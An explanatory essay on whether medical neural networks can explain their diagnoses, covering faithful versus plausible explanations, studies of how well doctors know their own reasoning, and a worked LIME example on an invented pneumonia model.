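# Whether neural networks can explain their decisions as a doctor explains a diagnosis

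## What it means to explain a diagnosis made by a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by running the program on thousands of examples with known answers and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs mostly match. Many neural networks used in medicine are classifiers, which assign an X-ray, a scan or a set of test results to one of several classes, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. A classifier outputs a label or a probability, while a doctor who reaches the same conclusion can usually also say why.

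The research field that tries to supply the missing reasons goes by the name of explainable AI. Its members do not agree on what a reason would be. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, found no settled view of what makes a medical explanation adequate. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer a fixed list of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Some 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. (The figures are approximate: in a hand check of 25 answers, the researchers agreed with the language model 88% of the time.)

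### From an X-ray to a probability

The chest X-ray classifier in *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is a convenient example. It is old, but its 121-layer design, DenseNet-121, is still in use. *Machine learning and machine learned prediction in chest X-ray images* (2025) compares DenseNet-121 with a network of only a few layers on more than 5,000 chest X-rays.

The computation starts by shrinking the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 50,176 brightness values. The first layer works on small patches of this grid. For each patch it multiplies every value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

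$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

For a patch of two pixels, the weights might be −1 and 2 and the constant −0.5. A dark pixel (0.2) followed by a bright one (0.9) gives −0.2 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.1. Swapping the pixels gives −0.9 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −1.0, which the network replaces with 0. These weights therefore pick out edges that run from dark to bright. Later layers do the same kind of arithmetic on the results of earlier ones. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations.

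The last layer produces one score for each disease. When exactly one of the classes must be right, a function called softmax turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose pneumonia has a score of 2.0 and heart failure 0.5. Then $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the probabilities are 7.39/9.04 ≈ 0.82 and 1.65/9.04 ≈ 0.18. A patient can have both diseases, so the version of CheXNet that covers 14 diseases instead applies the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each score separately. The same two scores would then give 0.88 and 0.62.

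Rajpurkar and colleagues trained the pneumonia version on 98,637 X-rays, with labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. For each image, the training procedure computed a penalty that grew as the network's probability for the correct label fell, then changed the weights to reduce it. The procedure did not specify that the network should look for lungs, fluid or infection, so the network could use any pattern in the pixels that lowered the penalty.

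### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone who has the file of weights can repeat the calculation and get the same 0.82, so in that sense nothing about the diagnosis is hidden. But the full record of one diagnosis consists of billions of multiplications and additions, too many for a person to follow. The network's nonlinear functions also make the effect of one pixel depend on the values of the others. Without them, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and a reader could look up a fixed weight for each pixel. The record also contains only numbers, while a person who asks for a reason wants to hear about the patient's lungs.

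The computer scientist Miller (2017) argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is not enough to explain something. A listener might work out an explanation from the chain, but for most AI models a lay user could not. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, even the designers of deep networks cannot scrutinise the reasoning behind each output.

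A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, uses similar arithmetic, but its input is text, which a program splits into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts into numbers. The last layer gives a score to every token in a vocabulary of many thousands, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An image classifier produces a diagnosis in a single pass through its layers, whereas a language model writes one in prose over many passes and can include a sentence beginning with "because". That sentence comes from the same process of picking likely tokens as the diagnosis did, and nothing in the process guarantees that the sentence describes the computation behind the diagnosis.

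### Three questions in one "why"

Someone who asks "why pneumonia?" may be asking about the patient, about the doctor or network that made the diagnosis, or about the reasons to believe the diagnosis.

When the question is about the patient, explaining a diagnosis means saying what makes it true and how the disease produces the symptoms. *The causal explanatory functions of medical diagnoses* (Maung, 2016) describes a two-way relation between diagnosis and symptoms. A physician infers heart failure from breathlessness, swollen legs and an abnormal electrocardiogram, and heart failure then explains these findings. Correlation is not enough for explanation. Calf pain is more common in people with a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the lung, but the embolism does not explain the pain, because a clot in the deep veins of the leg explains both. Maung adds that besides naming the right cause,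 an explanation requires some understanding of the mechanism that links it to the symptoms, which the physician brings from medical theory.

When we ask why a doctor or a network reached a diagnosis, we are asking what caused it to do so, and the true answer may be discreditable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference between explaining and justifying an act with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies it. Similarly, a doctor might diagnose pneumonia because the last three patients had it, and a network might output pneumonia because of a hospital's marker on the X-ray. Both could still be right about the patient.

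Asking for an explanation can also mean asking for evidence that the diagnosis is right. The philosopher of science Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of someone who remarks, "He must have died of a heart attack." A listener who asks why wants evidence that he did, not an account of how his heart failed. For a network, one possible answer is its track record. On 420 X-rays, CheXNet scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Four radiologists averaged 0.387, and the best of them scored 0.442. Each comparison used another radiologist's reading as the standard, so these low scores also reflect disagreement among radiologists. They are still some evidence for the network's diagnoses, though they don't show how it works. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque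 Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that belief in a model's output should rest on such a record rather than on the model's inner workings.

Mattioli and Pelillo describe a dispute over whether a good track record is enough in medicine. Alex London argues that accuracy should come before explanation, because medicine has often relied on treatments that demonstrably work even though nobody knew why. Christian Herzog replies that trust also needs justification and accountability, and Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations that state testable causal hypotheses. London's opponents want answers about the patient and about whoever or whatever makes the diagnosis, which a better track record would not provide.

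A doctor's answer often serves all three purposes at once. A doctor who says "There is a shadow in the right lower lobe, and she has had a fever for four days" points to the disease in the patient, reports what led to the conclusion (assuming the report is correct), and gives the listener evidence. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, a study of how patients rate medical consultations, likewise defines an effective diagnostic explanation as one that both interprets symptoms and justifies decisions.

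A network can provide one of the three without the others. Its output of 0.82 is a classification, and *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* argues that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* notes that most diagnostic systems associate data with disease and do not establish causes. Most explanation methods address only the network's judgment, by identifying which parts of the input or which steps inside the network caused the output.

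### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of a diagnosis can sound right and still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce sentences that sound like what a person would say, but nothing ties them to the classifier's computation. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a decision carries legal weight, as when a judge consults a model that predicts reoffending.

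Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested explanations of a model that predicted which people with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's disease. A separate method scored how much each kind of test had contributed to the prediction, and language models turned the scores into reports for clinicians. Kamalov took the complete records of 307 people and hid the results of up to four kinds of costly test. Without special instructions, reports from freely downloadable language models mentioned that a test was missing in only 48% of cases, and some cited the missing test as evidence. Naming the absent tests in the instructions raised the figure to 88%. The scores were also flawed, because the scoring method assigned between 12% and 23% of the credit to tests whose results the prediction model had never received.

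Looking at an explanation will not reveal such faults. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would need no explanation. *Machine learning and machine learned prediction in chest X-ray images* favours the 121-layer network partly because its highlighted regions fall on meaningful parts of the lung, which makes it "more logical from a human perspective". This shows only that the explanation is plausible. If the network had relied on something in the corner of the film, a faithful picture would have highlighted the corner and looked illogical.

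An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although every highlight misreports what the model used. Tests of faithfulness instead change the input. If an explanation ranks certain words as most important, deleting them should change the output, and deleting the lowest-ranked words should not. These tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse. They also expect no method to pass every test, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or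 kind of input.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model without changing it, while a built-in explanation is part of the computation that produces the output. If the model is a short list of if-then rules, for instance, the rule that applied to the patient is the reason for the result. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer models with built-in explanations where feasible, but nobody knows how to build them for language models and many other large networks. An explanation described as built-in may also be unfaithful. Many language networks compute attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on the others, and researchers took these for built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same tests to built-in explanations as to post-hoc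 ones.

Explanations also differ in scope. A highlighted X-ray explains one case. The complete list of rules explains a whole model, as would a well-supported statement that a network relies on hospital markers. A doctor seeing a patient usually needs an explanation of that case, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs an explanation of the model.

### What a faithful explanation leaves open

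Oh and Jin deny that we can conclude an explanation reveals how a disease works just because it is faithful to a network that predicts the disease reliably. They also deny that more reliability or more faithfulness would help. Reliability is how well the network's outputs match what happens in patients, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the network. Neither involves a comparison with the process by which the disease produces its effects.

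Researchers examined networks that others had trained to detect a viral infection on chest X-rays. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the output, highlighted the letters that mark left and right on the film. A test confirmed that the maps were correct. When the researchers swapped the letters on an infected patient's film with those on an uninfected patient's, the output changed much more than when they swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size. The letters predicted infection only because the positive and negative films came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps displayed letters and lung tissue in the same way, so the researchers had to know where the films came from and what radiologists examine to recognise the letters as a shortcut.

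Testing a network at more hospitals reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at one of them. Suppose sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the position and one that detects the disease will then give identical outputs on every patient anyone can find. A sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two networks, but someone has to obtain that case, by altering an image or finding a ward that positions everyone alike, and doing so requires prior knowledge of the disease.

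Even a network that diagnosed every possible patient correctly could reach its answers by steps unlike those in the body, because different computations can produce the same results. This also undermines one of the tests Jacovi and Goldberg catalogue, which rejects an explanation method if it gives different explanations for two models with the same outputs. If the models work differently, both explanations may be faithful.

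One reply is that designers could build causal knowledge of the disease into the network. Oh and Jin answer that the knowledge would then come from the designers, but they accept that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses worth testing, given some support from outside the model.

The argument is about scientific discovery, and it has less force in everyday diagnosis, where doctors often already have the outside knowledge. A radiologist who learns that a network relied on a patch of cloudy lung already knows that pneumonia looks like that. The argument is strongest when a network relies on something that no doctor recognises as a sign of disease.

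### What people expect when they ask why

An explanation also has to suit the person who asked. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He concludes that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else they had in mind, which he calls the foil. A fever, for example, helps explain why a doctor diagnosed pneumonia rather than heart failure, but does little to explain why the doctor did not diagnose influenza.

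Softmax fits this pattern. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, here 1.5, so explaining that difference answers the question "why pneumonia rather than heart failure?" A separate sigmoid for each disease compares pneumonia only with its absence. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, thinks this contrast is much harder to explain, because a full answer would have to list every cause.

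When people explain something, they also select one or two causes from many, with some bias in the choice. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so "0.82" is a poor answer to "why?" Finally, they explain in conversation and adjust to what the listener already knows. Miller illustrates these points with an imaginary program that classifies small animals. When a user asks why a picture shows a spider and not a beetle, the program's answer is that the animal has eight legs instead of six, and it leaves out eyes and wings. If the user then asks how it knows there are eight, it highlights the legs in the picture. If the user asks why the animal is not an octopus, it answers that it classifies only arthropods.

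Miller's account describes which explanations satisfy people, and that is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. He allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get someone to act well. Allowing this in a hospital would be dangerous. A selective explanation can still be faithful, since it can leave causes out and be right about those it names. But if a patch of cloudy lung and a hospital's marker both raised the score, a report that mentions only the lung will be accurate in what it says and still mislead a doctor at a hospital that uses different markers.

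## How doctors explain a diagnosis and how accurate their accounts are

People who complain that neural networks cannot explain their decisions usually assume that doctors can explain theirs. Psychologists have tested this assumption on doctors and the general public by comparing the reasons people give with the factors that measurably changed their decisions.

### What a good explanation contains

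Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012), in *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations*, wrote short case descriptions to study how hospital doctors diagnose heart failure. In one, a 74-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department short of breath. Her heart rate is 120, the bases of both lungs crackle, an X-ray shows fluid in her lungs, and her electrocardiogram suggests that her heart muscle is not getting enough blood. But she can lie flat without getting more breathless, her ankles are not swollen, her heart is of normal size, and she has no history of coronary disease.

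To explain a diagnosis of heart failure well, a doctor would cite the findings that support it (fluid in the lungs, crackles, a fast heartbeat) and the mechanism that connects them: when the left side of the heart pumps too weakly, pressure builds up in the veins of the lungs and pushes fluid into the air sacs. The doctor would also say why competing diagnoses, such as pneumonia, are less likely, and acknowledge the evidence against heart failure. Ankles that aren't swollen and a heart of normal size are evidence against heart failure that has lasted for months, but weaker evidence against heart failure that began this morning. The doctor would also say what would change the diagnosis, such as an ultrasound scan showing nothing wrong with the heart.

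Such an explanation is useful because a colleague can check it by listening to the lungs, questioning the mechanism or ordering the scan. But every sentence in it could be true of the patient even if the doctor had decided after a glance at the X-ray and ignored the other evidence.

### Two routes to a diagnosis

Doctors can reach a diagnosis by testing hypotheses step by step. They think of a few possible diseases early, work out which findings each would produce, and look for findings that distinguish them. If heart failure and pneumonia seem equally likely, and a finding is four times as common in heart failure as in pneumonia, the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1 in favor of heart failure. Few doctors do this arithmetic, but such a finding shifts their judgment in the same direction.

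Doctors can also recognise a disease at once because the patient resembles others they have seen. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, compares this to chess. Over about ten years, a master learns 50,000 to 100,000 meaningful arrangements of pieces, and can therefore take in a position from a real game far better than a novice. With randomly placed pieces, the master does little better than the novice.

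Radiologists seem to combine a quick impression with a slower search. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) describes an influential model in which they first compare the whole image with normal anatomy at a glance, then use that impression to guide the search. Eye-movement recordings fit this model. Experts look at a true abnormality within a second or two, then spend another five to ten seconds mostly checking for others.

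Doctors who test hypotheses one by one can later describe the steps they took. When they recognize a condition instantly, there may be no such steps to describe, and they have to put the explanation together afterwards.

### Measuring what a doctor relies on

Judgement analysis estimates how much each piece of information, or cue, matters to a particular doctor. Researchers write dozens of case descriptions, known as paper patients, that differ in cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and so on. The doctor judges each case, for example by marking on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely he or she would be to prescribe a drug. The researchers then fit an equation to that one doctor's answers:

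$$J = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n + \text{error}$$

Here $J$ is the judgement, each $x$ is the value of a cue, and each $b$ is a weight. Regression finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors. (The equation needs no constant if researchers measure each variable from its average.) If $x_1$ is smoking and $b_1$ is −15, the doctor's judgements are on average 15 points lower for smokers than for otherwise identical non-smokers. To compare cues with different units, researchers rescale them so that each weight gives the effect of a typical change in its cue. They then ask the doctor how much each cue mattered and correlate these ratings with the fitted weights. A correlation of 1 means the two follow exactly the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

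The cues should vary independently, because if every smoker in the cases also had high cholesterol, nobody could tell whether smoking or cholesterol had influenced the doctor's judgment. But varying the cues independently also produces some unusable cases. Hancock and colleagues had to discard 41 of their 81 computer-generated cases because they were implausible or described a healthy person.

Doctors seem to judge patients described on paper much as they judge real ones. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes a study in which rheumatologists assessed patients in the clinic and, some weeks later, assessed the same observations on paper. In a typical result, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.9, although agreement was weaker in a similar study of ear infections.

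Kirwan and colleagues also found that equations fitted to rheumatologists' judgements of one set of patients explained 88% of the variation in their judgements of a new set. The policies that the rheumatologists described, even after judging all the cases, explained only 34%. Two rheumatologists who shared patients in the same department gave similar accounts of how they judged the severity of arthritis, but the weights fitted to their judgements had little in common. One relied heavily on the patient's own overall rating of the disease, which the other ignored.

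Doctors who give each other inaccurate reasons may not find out why they disagree. Two clinicians wanted to agree on which patients were suitable for a trial, and their judgements of 90 patients described on paper correlated at 0.63. After they spent an hour discussing their decisions in detail, the correlation on new patients was almost unchanged at 0.64. They then spent another hour discussing graphs of the weights fitted to their judgements, and the correlation rose to 0.76. The graphs may not explain the whole rise, because the clinicians had already spent an hour discussing their decisions.

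Most of this research is about severity or treatment, but Hancock and colleagues applied a closely related method to diagnosis. They asked eight doctors whether each patient described on paper had suspected heart failure. The two junior doctors gave the chest X-ray 43% of the total weight and the three consultants gave it 26%. The three middle-ranking doctors gave it only 6% and relied mainly on lung sounds and a history of heart disease, yet they agreed with the consultants more often than the juniors did. Eight doctors are too few to generalise about rank, but the result suggests that doctors, like networks, can reach similar answers while using the evidence differently.

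### Whether doctors know their own weights

Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues'. The doctors recognised the policies they had stated no better than the policies the researchers had fitted to their decisions.

Harries's (1995) doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, appears to report the same experiment in more detail. Each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of weights, one of which was his or her own, and chose three, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For cholesterol-lowering drugs, 57% of the doctors picked out their fitted policy and 60% their stated one. For drugs that prevent migraine, both figures were 40%. The doctors therefore knew something about what distinguished them from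 other doctors. The similar success rates for stated and fitted policies are harder to interpret, because about ten months had passed and the doctors may have forgotten what they had said.

The second experiment is more informative because it suggests where the stated reasons come from. Thirty doctors made prescribing decisions on a computer that revealed each piece of information only when they selected it, so Harries, Evans and Dennis could record what each doctor looked at as well as what affected the decision. The doctors' ratings of importance resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not the pattern of what had affected their decisions.

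In the thesis, among the 19 doctors whose habits had stayed stable between two tasks, ratings of the cues correlated 0.65 with how often the doctors had looked at each cue and 0.46 with its measured influence. The second figure is lower partly because the doctors had given the ratings after an earlier task; the ratings correlated 0.55 with the cues' influence in that task. Even so, a simple log of the doctors' clicks predicted their use of the cues about as well as their own accounts did.

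Across the thesis, about four of the 12 or 13 available cues influenced the average doctor, and doctors tended to overrate some of the others. Attention would explain the overrating. A doctor who always asks about family history will remember asking, and may report that the answer mattered even if it never changed a prescription. Harries also found support for another explanation, that doctors may have an ideal of good practice that guides both what they look at and what they say is important.

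One objection to all these comparisons is that the equation adds up separate effects, and doctors may not think that way. Suppose a patient's reluctance to take tablets lowers the doctor's score by 60 points, but only when the drug is medically warranted, which happens in one case out of five. Over all the cases, regression will give reluctance an average effect of 60 × 0.2 = 12 points. A doctor who calls reluctance very important will seem to overrate it, despite being right about the cases in which it matters. Harries tested this explanation for the overrating and rejected it.

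The objection still has some force for the field as a whole. An equation can predict a doctor's judgements well without describing how the doctor makes them. Luchins discusses a hospital where junior doctors sent 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit. Researchers offered them a card with a statistical formula. The doctors' decisions improved when they had only heard about the formula, and stayed better after the researchers took the card away. A two-step rule could account for this: admit anyone with a certain abnormality on the electrocardiogram, and otherwise admit only those whose main complaint is chest pain and who have one other warning sign. Nobody asked the doctors what they were doing. In this report's terms, a fitted equation is a post-hoc explanation of a doctor's judgements, and it may be unfaithful, as the doctor's own explanation may be.

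### How well people in general know their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against self-knowledge in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

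People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another experiment, students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving the readers found the passage. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's impact. Students who had read the shorter version predicted nearly the same effect when shown the missing lines.

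That last detail supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They argue that people asked for their reasons consult a theory about what usually causes such a response, rather than looking inward, and that an outsider with the same theory would give the same answer. On this view, reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither. A doctor would correctly cite a shadow on the lung but miss the influence of having seen three pneumonia patients that morning. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

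*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favourable result. In three studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers fitted weights to the choices, as in judgement analysis, but also allowed for shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute. Allowing for shortcuts mattered because only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum that earlier research had assumed everyone used.

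Stated and fitted weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Excluding the many people who relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less good at describing how they combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% described this correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

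To test whether an outsider could do as well, Morris and colleagues ran two further studies in which observers saw all of another person's choices and earned money for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This is evidence against the idea that people only apply common theories to themselves, although it does not rule out other private knowledge, such as memories of earlier choices. The result also surprised specialists, as a sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

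In Harries's thesis, the comparable correlations for doctors range from about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the task and the calculation. These are closer to the figure for films than to the figure for homes. The comparison is rough because Harries did not account for shortcuts in doctors' decisions, and Morris and colleagues suggest that ignoring shortcuts understates people's accuracy.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Morris and colleagues told people to notice how they were choosing, then asked them about nine plausible attributes laid out in a table, whereas Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that nobody would think to list. People may know fairly well how they weigh the considerations in front of them but know very little about what else influences them. With real patients, doctors must gather and interpret the findings before they can weigh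 them. Judgement analysis cannot reveal much about that stage, because the researchers have already gathered the findings and put them on paper.

### Knowledge that doctors cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this sort tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only a heart, some ribs and a few blotches, and the radiologist's comments seem made up. After weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see the lungs, and later the scars and signs of disease in them. Polanyi argues that experts focus on what the details mean rather than on the details themselves, and so may be unable to list them.

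Luchins cites laboratory evidence for the same idea. People can learn to tell which strings of letters obey a hidden set of rules long before they can describe the rules. After much practice they can describe some of them. But when researchers gave these descriptions to people who had not practised, they performed worse than the people who had written them, so the descriptions left out some of what the writers knew.

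Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) studied radiologists' first impressions of mammograms in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. One of the researchers told the Boston radio station WBUR (2016) that radiologists often say of an image, "I just know it's bad." To test this, the researchers showed radiologists mammograms for half a second each. The radiologists rated how abnormal each image was and then marked the abnormality on an outline of the breast. The researchers scored the ratings with d′ (d-prime), the distance between the ratings of abnormal and normal images in units of their spread. Guessing would give a d′ of 0.

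For images of a single breast, d′ was 1.16, which corresponds to about 72% correct if half the images are abnormal and the radiologist favours neither answer. But the radiologists marked the right place no more often than they would have by chance. d′ was still 0.59 when the image showed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other, so they cannot have been relying on a glimpse of a tumour.

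Carrigan and colleagues doubt that radiologists detect abnormalities without knowing where they are. They point out that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, and that a click just outside a tumour counted as a miss. They showed 12 experienced readers images with a single distinct mass, for as little as a quarter of a second. In dense breasts, where masses are hard to see, readers who had detected the mass clicked on it 11% of the time, against 4% by chance. When the researchers accepted near misses, the figure rose to 20%, against 9% by chance. For these difficult images, lucky guesses could explain why readers sometimes detected a mass without locating it.

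That is a good argument about masses, but Evans and colleagues had also included distortions of the breast tissue that have no clear boundary, and the results for healthy breasts have nothing to do with locating a mass. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) included mammograms taken before any cancer was visible, from women who later developed it. The typical radiologist of the 23 tested scored a randomly chosen early image above a randomly chosen normal one 55.5% of the time, a real but tiny improvement on the 50% expected by chance. For images with a visible cancer, the figure was 81%.

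An individual radiologist's first impression is also unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice, and only 13 were consistent enough to meet the study's minimum standard. More time does not make the impression clearer either. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found no marked difference between half a second and unlimited viewing.

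Radiologists don't diagnose cancer from a half-second look, but a first impression may prompt a closer search. If the search turns up a suspicious spot, the radiologist will mention it in the report. The spot is a good reason to do a biopsy, but it only partly explains why the radiologist became suspicious.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to argue that people expect too much of machines. Human decision-makers are opaque too, often to themselves. When we ask them for reasons, we want to hear what they took into account and what they were trying to achieve, not a description of their neurons. We accept or reject their decisions based on those reasons. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines' decisions should be explained in the same way, and that demanding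 an account of their inner workings holds machines to a higher standard than people.

One reply is that we can cross-question a doctor, as the two clinicians who spent an hour on their disagreement did with each other. A colleague can ask whether the diagnosis would still be heart failure if the 74-year-old had a fever, and can follow up an evasive answer. This is very useful for testing whether the diagnosis is justified. It is less useful for finding out what led the doctor to it, because the doctor may answer the follow-up question from the same theory as the first. Language models also answer follow-up questions, and researchers can compare the models' stated reasons with what changes their output.

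A stronger reply is that doctors share our concepts. "Crackles at both bases" means something to every other doctor, who can listen for them whether or not they were what convinced the first. A network's decision may depend on a combination of pixels for which nobody has a name. Zerilli and colleagues could answer that the half-second impression of a mammogram has no name either. But radiologists must back up such an impression with something visible before they act on it, and a bare probability from a network comes with nothing to look for. (Whether doctors do look, when a machine gives them reasons, is a separate question.)

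Doctors are also accountable for their errors. A patient can complain or sue, and a regulator can take away a licence, which gives doctors a motive to take care. This accountability does not depend on accurate introspection, because a court considers whether the evidence justified the decision, and an expert witness can judge that. A hospital or manufacturer could accept the same liability for a network, but it would need more information than a label to defend each decision.

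No doctor could give a complete and faithful account of their reasoning, so it is unreasonable to require one from a network before anyone may use it. That does not mean doctors and networks should be held to the same standard. A doctor's odd habit affects that doctor's patients, while a network that relies on a shortcut repeats it in every hospital that installs it. Networks are also much easier to investigate. Researchers can run a network on the same X-ray a thousand times, changing one detail each time, whereas a doctor would get tired and remember the previous version.

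## Explaining a prediction by the patient's features

Many medical models work from a record instead of an image. Their inputs are separate facts about the patient, such as age, temperature, blood results and whether there is a cough. Researchers call these facts features. A doctor already knows what each one means, so an explanation only has to say what each one did to the output. The usual methods are post-hoc: a program alters facts in the record, runs the model again and compares the outputs, without looking at the model's weights. (Some of the same methods, applied to patches of an image, produce heat maps.)

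A small invented model makes it easier to see what the methods do. It estimates the probability of pneumonia from three signs, each of which counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.2\cdot\text{fever} + 0.6\cdot(\text{cough and low oxygen})$$

The last term counts only if the patient has both a cough and low oxygen. The model diagnoses pneumonia when $f$ is at least 0.5. We don't need a separate method to explain this equation because we can read it directly, which also lets us check every explanation against it.

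| Signs present | Output | Pneumonia? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | No |
| Cough only, or low oxygen only | 0.1 | No |
| Fever only | 0.3 | No |
| Fever and one of the other two | 0.3 | No |
| Cough and low oxygen | 0.7 | Yes |
| All three | 0.9 | Yes |

Take a patient with all three signs, for whom the output is 0.9. Why does the model diagnose pneumonia?

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It treats a model much as judgement analysis treats a doctor. The program makes many variants of the patient's record by switching off randomly chosen signs, and runs the model on each. It then gives each variant $z$ a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the real patient $x$:

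$$\pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight shrinks. Finally, the program fits a simple model $g$ to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The first part adds up the squared errors of $g$, weighting errors close to the patient most heavily. The second part, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to rule out sums with more than a set number of features. In their example, a model has diagnosed a patient with flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

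With three signs there are only eight variants, so a program can use all of them instead of a random sample. Suppose that each sign switched off halves a variant's weight. The best-fitting sum is then

$$g = -0.17 + 0.2\cdot\text{fever} + 0.4\cdot\text{cough} + 0.4\cdot\text{low oxygen}$$

A different $\sigma$ gives different weights. If all eight variants count equally, cough and low oxygen get 0.3 each. If $\sigma$ is so small that variants missing two or three signs hardly count, cough and low oxygen get 0.6 each. Close to the patient, removing the cough always lowers the prediction by 0.6, because low oxygen is still there. Across all eight variants, removing it lowers the prediction by 0.6 in half the cases and not at all in the others, which averages 0.3. The regressions in judgement analysis average a doctor's habits in the same way. A reader cannot interpret a weight of 0.4 for cough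 without knowing $\sigma$.

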